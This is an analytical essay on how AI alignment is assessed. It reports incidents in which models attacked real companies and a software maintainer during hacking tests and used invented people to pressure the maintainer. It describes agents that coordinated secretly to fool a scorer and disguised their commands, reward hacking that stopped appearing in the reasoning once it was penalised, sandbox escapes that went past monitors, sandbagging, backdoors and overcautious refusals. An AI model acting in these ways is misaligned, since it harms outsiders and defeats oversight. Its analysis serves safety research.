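
The internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, writing roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and running experiments. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Some of the evidence was mixed. The model treated 31% of the evidence as real, whereas a fresh copy that saw each piece separately treated 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

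Its decision to stop probably was. The researchers repeatedly restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten actions each time. It backed off in 5.5% of these re-runs, and never did so when the company's name was fictitious.

A low rate per re-run does not mean that the model would rarely have stopped in the end. If every stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it had stopped after k stretches would be

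1 − 0.945^k,

which reaches about one half when k is 12, or after some 120 actions. But if the model's decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth. In either case, one transcript in which a model stopped was poor evidence that the model reliably stops, and in July Anthropic had cited it as a ground for cautious optimism.

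Other results were more favorable to the research model. When the researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This supports part of the July verdict, since a better harness would probably have prevented the break-in. The model also admitted at least some bias whenever the researchers challenged its reasoning.

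Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised, and its best guess was that the company had some arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers then asked who had granted permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

The edited transcripts fit this account. Adding a record that showed the business was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the site (67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record). When the site displayed a banner forbidding access, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. The operator's note reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded to evidence about permission, but it hardly ever looked for any. It raised ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

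Anthropic also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it eventually broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic finds this case less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to quit. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

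### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic could learn little from a handful of transcripts about how often a model would behave this way, so it built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor generated the simulated surroundings. Anthropic then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

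Mythos 5's rate is much too high to dismiss the original incident as one unlucky run. The absolute rates are less informative, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises them, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits.

Better counting also can't show why the models in the recreated incidents believed they were in a simulation. They were right, whereas the models in the real incidents had been wrong to believe it. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the others it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. These results fit two explanations. Clumsy messages from the auditor may have given the simulation away, in which case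 the inference was sound and the harmful actions are less alarming. Or the models may have seized on a convenient excuse, in which case they might do the same on the real internet.

The results also don't show steady improvement from one model to the next. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, committed severe harm in 22% of the simulated runs, less often than the two newer models. Anthropic cautions against using the exercise to rank models precisely. The newer models did look clearly better on separate tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted a breakout in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

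### Deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident in the last week of July. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

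UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's excuse in July, that a prompt had wrongly described internet access as unavailable, therefore doesn't apply here. Some of UK AISI's prompts had a different fault and made the exercise look impossible within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve it. In August UK AISI said it could not be certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world.

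Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

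After about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited the attack prevented it in 22 of 25 samples.

On a functional reading, a belief has to guide what a system does, and the answer Mythos 5 gave when questioned plainly did not guide what it did on the task. Perhaps the model never used the knowledge while it was working, or perhaps it did but the task mattered more. The experiment does not show which, and the two explanations would call for different remedies. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, a model could pass an alignment test made up of questions and still go on to attack people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum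 and Young had this kind of failure in mind when they criticised questionnaires.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

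Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons more often than any other model the researchers tested. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it hardly helps to tell whether the maintainer was an AI or a human. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would presumably produce errors in both directions.

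### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Motive was also in dispute in the case that prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while attempting a hacking benchmark. They coordinated it on a message board that they were not supposed to have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, although the obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the benchmark's answers.

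The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts. They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks, so the agents had little need to steal answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

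This inference is more secure than one based only on what the agents wrote, because their actions also support it: an agent that already has something is probably not breaking in to get it. The inference is still limited because the investigation mostly covered a single week, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained commands that the agents had successfully disguised, though all on a small scale.

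Many of the OpenAI agents had decided that their tasks were impossible and were trying to get a passing score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Axios' early report, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), said that both companies' incidents suggested models focused on completing their assigned evaluations instead of pursuing independent goals, but this is true of the OpenAI agents only in a narrow sense. They also realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so a mistaken belief that it was harmless can't excuse them.

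### New evidence or a new standard?

Anthropic gave the same six runs one verdict in July and a different one in September. On one reading, this is a counterexample to the determination thesis, because the runs' behaviour can't have fixed the verdict.

One of Anthropic's monitoring experiments seems to support this reading. Researchers ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the same actions.

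But the determination thesis compares systems with the same measurement record, and both the monitor and Anthropic had a different record each time. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic added the answers of fresh copies, edited re-runs, follow-up questions and interpretability results to the original transcripts. The thesis therefore allows the verdicts to differ. Most of the additions recorded what the models wrote or did when given other inputs, so the verdicts are also consistent with a wider thesis, on which behaviour across every possible input fixes the verdict. Only the interpretability results go beyond behaviour, and Anthropic gave them little weight.

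This second reading fits Mythos 5 well. Even someone who kept to the July standard and accepted that a reasonable false belief excuses an attack should change their verdict given the new evidence. The model's belief no longer looks reasonable, and making the model doubt it did not reduce the attacks.

This explanation works less well for Opus 4.7. Anthropic knew in July that this model had recognised a real system and carried on, and that in two of the four runs it had reasoned that the company must be part of the challenge. The main thing Anthropic learned afterwards was that the model mostly held back when it saw that access was forbidden. That is to the model's credit, yet the verdict became harsher. In July, the model's assumption that it had permission helped to explain its conduct, but by September its failure to check that assumption counted as recklessness. Some of the new evidence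 did support a harsher verdict, such as how rarely the model questioned its authority, but a good part of the change seems to come from a stricter standard.

Anthropic's treatment of goals suggests the same thing. Both times, it found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. In July it treated this as a reason not to call the incidents an alignment failure, but in September only as a reason to think that the misalignment was not of a new kind. Two assessors could know all of M₂ and still disagree about which use of that finding is right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) offers a third standard, describing alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. By that standard, Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer would not have been aligned even if the model had been sincerely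 mistaken about the internet.

The two verdicts also conflict less than they appear to, because in July Anthropic was mainly comparing causes and in September it was mainly classifying conduct. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is compatible with the models having behaved badly once they reached the internet, and with their conduct also being a cause.

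On July 30, a stricter assessor might have called Mythos 5 misaligned, since the argument from the calendar date and the search for money were already public. But that assessor could not have ruled out that the model was sincerely confused and would have stopped if it had seen better evidence. The edited re-runs made this explanation much less plausible, at least for Mythos 5.

Both verdicts on these incidents come from Anthropic, which developed the models. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff, for an initial eight weeks that the two organisations can extend. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's broader assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,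 but they based it solely on the company's August risk report, not on an investigation of the transcripts.

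## Whether internal and training evidence would settle the verdict

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed that evaluators test how well developers understand their models, not only how the models behave. Hubinger accepted behavioural tests for capabilities but thought they would fail for alignment once a model might be trying to deceive its testers. Catching such a model means outwitting a capable adversary, which may be harder than finding a training process that doesn't create one. Hubinger also worried that if "safe" came to mean passing an outside auditor's behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to do more about deception.

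An understanding-based evaluation would require the developer to explain what kind of model it had made and why training had produced that kind. Hubinger wanted the requirement to become stricter as models became more capable. The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to prove that they understood a model. Hubinger considered several methods and found each insufficient. One of them, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by scrambling the parts that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. But the explanation "the whole model is relevant" passes trivially, because it leaves nothing to scramble.

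There is still no accepted standard of this kind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because researchers don't yet understand models' internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them. But researchers have since run blind audits with access to models' internals, and some developers publish a good deal about how they trained their models. Measurements of capabilities and behaviour leave out both kinds of evidence, and the determination thesis might be defensible if it included them.

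### Having the weights and reading them

One of the two imaginary invoice programs, Birch, held back fraudulent payments only because a bug made it predict every time that an auditor would notice. No test of its behaviour could reveal this, but a programmer who opened the code would find the line that checks whether an auditor would notice. For ordinary software, reading the code can settle a question about aims that behaviour leaves open.

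A language model's weights contain an answer in the same sense. Together with the input and any random numbers used to choose words, they fix what the model will write, in tested and untested situations alike. Let W(x) be the weights of a system x. For a fixed setting and a fixed standard, it is very plausible that

if W(x) = W(y), then V(x) = V(y).

But this is true mainly because x and y are then copies of each other. Assessors base their verdicts on what they have managed to extract from the weights. If R(x) stands for all the readings that their tools have produced, the useful version of the thesis is

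if M(x) = M(y) and R(x) = R(y), then V(x) = V(y),

and this can fail, since two different networks may give the same readings. Santos-Grueiro's proof about behavioural tests carries over directly, because it doesn't matter to the mathematics whether the data come from outside the system or inside it. How much the readings narrow the possibilities is a question about the tools.

### How interpretability tools work

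Most interpretability tools start from a model's activations. To build a linear probe for deception, researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers and find weights w such that the score w · a is high when the activations a come from a deceptive answer. They can then score new answers. But the probe may respond to something else that the deceptive examples share, just as the measures of test awareness may only have been detecting layout.

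A sparse autoencoder is more exploratory, since researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. It approximates the activations as a sum,

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k.

The constant b and the directions d, called features, are the same for every text. Training keeps nearly all the strengths f at zero for any given word. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "criticism of government". The name is an interpretation, and another researcher may choose a different one from the same passages.

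Steering tests cause and effect. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is writing and see how the output changes.

### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had planted in a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores, not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

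Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recall in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

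This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and the losing team may have been unlucky. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which was more important. Searching the data may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had put documents about the objective in it. If an aim arose by accident, there might be no document that described it. Every team also investigated the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

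### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They instilled 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, using either example conversations or documents describing each behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Instead of human teams, they used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model and then made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

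The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% and required no access to the model's internals. The tool had another model write many document openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Outside the chat format, a model may output information that it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

Tools that used the internals did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty did worst, with a success rate of 22.3% overall. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

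Sometimes the tool found the evidence but the agent didn't understand it. One model had a hidden habit of hard-coding the expected test answers into its programs. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the habit.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might have used these clues better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much today's tools help a mediocre auditor than about what interpretability can ever achieve. The planted behaviours may also have been too easy to find, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces. The tools' usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and nobody knows which training method produces models most like one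 that went wrong by accident.

### Accusing the innocent

UK AISI ran a game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team prepared five models. Two simulated deliberate underperformance by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless models that performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

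The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, identifying one of the two underperforming models but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. If they had flagged every model without investigating, they would have classified two correctly.

The probes improved on the transcripts by correctly indicating deception in one of the underperforming models on many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless models' double negatives, so a high reading could come from a model that was hiding its ability or from one with a peculiar style. Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked inside Mythos 5 for unwritten doubts about whether the model's targets were simulated, and it treated the results as weak evidence.

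In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on one correct example from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Such training therefore helps measure a model's true capability even when nobody can diagnose the underperformance, but it helps much less in determining whether the model was deceptive.

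The opposing team had set out to fool the auditors, and models that underperform for other reasons may be easier to catch.

### What written reasoning can show

A chain of thought is part of a model's output and part of how the model works out its answer. The model computes each new word from the words before it, including those it has just written. If a problem takes more steps than the network can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Reading a chain of thought can therefore reveal steps that the final answer leaves out.

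*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended checking a model's chain of thought for signs of intent to misbehave. It also acknowledged that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes two claims about a model's written reasoning. The stronger is that the reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reached its answer, and Anthropic has little confidence that this is true of any frontier model. The weaker is that if the reasoning doesn't legibly discuss a subject, the model probably isn't thinking about that subject in a long series of steps.

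Anthropic tested one way in which the weak claim could be false. A model might use its choice of words as a private code, so that the text carried different reasoning from what a reader would see. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed such a code, and the model solved mathematics problems as well as before. This is good evidence that the model didn't rely on a code in mathematics, though a model might behave differently in other subjects. The weak claim also has little bearing on misbehaviour that doesn't take many steps, which Anthropic acknowledges may include subtle sandbagging.

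### Google's misplaced penalty

Developers can damage this evidence by training on it. If they penalise a model for shortcuts it describes in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Google gave an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the task is marked. Over a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning,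 while the share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model didn't become more honest in its work. Features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. If these features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, of which

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

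were silent. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. That is only a rough estimate, because the features are an indirect sign of hacking. But someone who monitored the words alone would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than further training alone, made the model stop mentioning hacks in the other run. A chain of thought free of suspicious remarks can therefore mean either that the model isn't reward hacking or that it has learned not to mention it, and an assessor needs to know about the training to tell which. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger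 model.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that calculated rewards access to the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

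OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) presented a limitation of its models as reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes while reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there. That reassurance has since weakened. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are deteriorating. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are deteriorating faster than the institute had expected.

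Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. This matters for Anthropic's weak claim because the more a model can work out without writing, the less we can infer when it doesn't mention a subject.

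Recent models are also better at leaving specific things out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

Monitors that see only a model's actions have become less reliable too. UK AISI told models to escape from several simulated sandboxes. In the weakest one, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These figures measure capability, not how often the model would escape without being told to. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. UK AISI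 still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is difficult to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning.

The causes seem to be a basic part of how developers improve models. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing down the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

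Assessors can also miss such an ability because nobody has measured it. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, nobody knew it had very strong control over its chain of thought, because OpenAI's benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

### What the training history adds

Suppose two students get 95% on the same exam, and one of them had the questions in advance. Their answers may be identical, but only one result is good evidence of what the student knows. The same applies to two models with equal scores if one developer trained its model on the test.

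To put invented numbers on this, suppose half of all candidate models are well behaved in general, and that these pass a test 95% of the time. The others pass 20% of the time if they have never seen anything like the test, and 95% of the time if they have trained on it. After a pass, the probability that an untrained model is well behaved is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

For the model that trained on the test, it is still 50%, so the test has provided no information at all.

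Training on similar material is harder to judge. It might teach a model a narrow trick, but it is also how developers make models safer. OpenAI found that rewarding good conduct in conversations about health improved models' results on other subjects. An assessor would want to know how different the training material was from the test, and whether behaviour also improved in areas where the model had not been trained.

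Anthropic says it tries to preserve this distinction by not training directly on its alignment audits or monitors. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, the company builds a small separate test that reproduces it and uses that test to compare fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the original audit or monitor. For example, Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for models that resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces, using training data very different from the blackmail test.

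Some information still leaks from the audits into the training, as Anthropic accepts, because the company acts on what the audits find. Selection can do this without any training on the test. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck, and a developer tries 20 independently trained bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If 19 versions of a system fail a test before one passes, an assessor who sees only the passing result can't tell it from a pass on the first attempt. The assessor needs the full history, including the 19 failures.

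Training records can also be evidence of what a model is likely to have learned. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether its training tasks would reward seeking power, and found none that scored highly for this. During training, automated monitors looked for reward hacking. In testing, a main part of this monitoring system reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic hacks. But when Mythos Preview rewrote hacks to be less conspicuous, with up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the level that would have counted as a severe problem. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically difficult, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

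Even perfect monitoring of the training data would miss some causes of misalignment, because examples that are harmless individually may together teach something nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If such measurements become reliable, developers could explain why a model has a trait as well as detect it.

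Anthropic has done this on a small scale, and it comes close to what Hubinger had in mind. A Claude model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to certain features of style in the prompts, showed that changing the style changed the refusal rate, and corrected an imbalance between existing training datasets without adding any examples of safety research. Repairing a behaviour without training on it directly is fairly strong evidence that the developer has understood the cause. However, excessive refusals are a much simpler problem than a hidden aim.

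Training history affects how much an assessor should trust a score, but it doesn't affect whether a model is safe. Two models with exactly the same weights would act alike in the same setting, even if their developers had trained them differently.

### Flaws that full access may not reveal

There can be no general guarantee that better tools will close the gap between having a model's weights and knowing what the model will do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw that no efficient method can detect, even if the inspector has the complete network and all its training data. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

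One of their constructions uses a simple kind of network that answers yes or no, perhaps to a loan application. It first calculates many features of the input x,

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + cᵢ)),

where gᵢ and cᵢ are random numbers. Training then finds a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the network answers yes if the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … is positive.

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one chooses a secret change s to the input and draws numbers that look the same but have a hidden regularity: gᵢ · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Because

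cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt),

it follows that φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x) for every feature. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer. Anyone who knows s can turn a rejected application into an approved one by altering it slightly. To everyone else the network looks like one that an honest trainer would have produced.

The weights of such a network determine whether it has the flaw, so the determination thesis holds if its base is the weights, but fails if the base is what an inspector with realistic computing power can learn from them. The auditing games support a weaker conclusion, because immature tools could explain the failures in those games.

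The theorem covers networks much simpler than language models, and only flaws that someone plants deliberately. It doesn't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws, or that inspectors will miss the flaws that it does produce.

The training history could also help rule out this flaw, which inspecting the finished network can't do. The trainer can hide the regularity because they choose the random numbers. If a trusted outsider supplied those numbers and could verify that the trainer had used them, the trainer couldn't build in the hidden regularity.

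### Narrowing the possibilities

Each of these kinds of evidence can be useful without identifying a system uniquely. Different kinds can exclude different explanations of a clean record, and one can suggest where to look with another. One of the models in *AuditBench* had a hidden bias against regulating AI, which the agent discovered in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 when a sparse autoencoder showed it features about regulation and criticism of government. These suggested a hypothesis, which the agent confirmed by questioning the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. With a tool that only varied the prompts, the agent succeeded in 15, so it didn't strictly need internal evidence.

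Combining evidence works best when the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that it then passes three assessments: a behavioural test, an inspection of its internals and a review of its training. A well-aligned model would always pass, and a misaligned one passes each with a probability of one half. If the three are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1 in 4 to

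1/4 × (1/2)³ = 1/32,

which is a probability of about 3%. Ten such assessments would bring it down to about 0.02%.

Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten can get through every assessment, perhaps because it recognises them all. Write c for this share. After n assessments the odds are

1/4 × (c + (1 − c)(1/2)ⁿ).

With c = 0.1, the probability is about 5% after three assessments and about 2.5% after ten. A thousand assessments would hardly lower it further, because they would catch only the models that were already easy to catch.

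Assessors should therefore ask which weaknesses their methods share. Tests of behaviour and readings of the chain of thought have an important one in common, since a model that knows someone is watching may change both. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of the runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them about a monitor. A search of the training data doesn't have this weakness, because the model can't change what its developer trained it on.

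Anthropic bases its confidence in Mythos Preview's training on what it calls independent lines of evidence: monitoring of the training data, the lack of rewards for seeking power, and its experience with earlier models. These are only partly independent. Anthropic judged the earlier models with many of the same methods, so if those methods always miss some kind of misalignment, they would miss it in every model. Anthropic did give the argument from earlier models less weight than before, but because Mythos Preview was a larger advance in capability than previous releases, not because of this overlap in methods.

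## How much evidence a verdict needs, and who decides

If an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and the model then passes three independent assessments, the assessor should lower that estimate to about 3%. More testing might change the estimate, but it can't establish whether 3% is low enough to release the model, because that depends on what happens if the assessor is wrong.

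### Inductive risk

Evidence is rarely complete, so anyone who accepts a claim risks accepting a false one, and anyone who rejects it risks rejecting a true one. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it makes ethics an unavoidable part of science:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
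3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Deciding how serious a mistake would be is an ethical judgement.
5. Therefore, scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug is more likely to kill someone.

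Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks causing needless regulation, while leaving them out risks exposing people to a toxic chemical. AI evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether a model's unexplained edit to a file counts as covert sabotage. The labels they record may therefore already reflect somebody's view of which mistake is worse.

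In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should only say how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on that. One reason is that the same finding has many uses. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to laboratory monkeys, and no single level of confidence is right for both. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than a vaccine, so the point applies even more strongly to it.

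Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and could be wrong about that too. This isn't entirely convincing, because a scientist can report a range, or say how uncertain the estimate is, without accepting any single number. Jeffrey's division of labour also works well in some fields, such as weather forecasting, where forecasters can check whether it rained on 30% of the days when they predicted a 30% chance of rain. But nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophe this way, so people who use them have to rely heavily on the judgement of whoever made them.

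Isaac Levi objected instead that only decisions about how to act require such value judgements, not decisions about what to believe. But releasing a model is an act, so Rudner's argument still applies to release decisions even if Levi is right. If evaluators follow Jeffrey's advice and report only a probability, somebody else has to decide whether to release the model. Postponing the decision doesn't avoid it, because a delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts.

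### The same odds, two decisions

Suppose that two assessors agree that releasing a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster, and that the release would otherwise bring a benefit of 1 unit. One puts the harm of the disaster at 500 units and the other at 5,000. If p is the probability of the disaster, L the harm and B the benefit, an assessor who goes by averages should approve the release when

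p · L < B.

The first assessor calculates an expected harm of 0.5 units, which is less than the benefit, and so approves. The second calculates 5 units and so refuses. They have the same evidence and use the same probability, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

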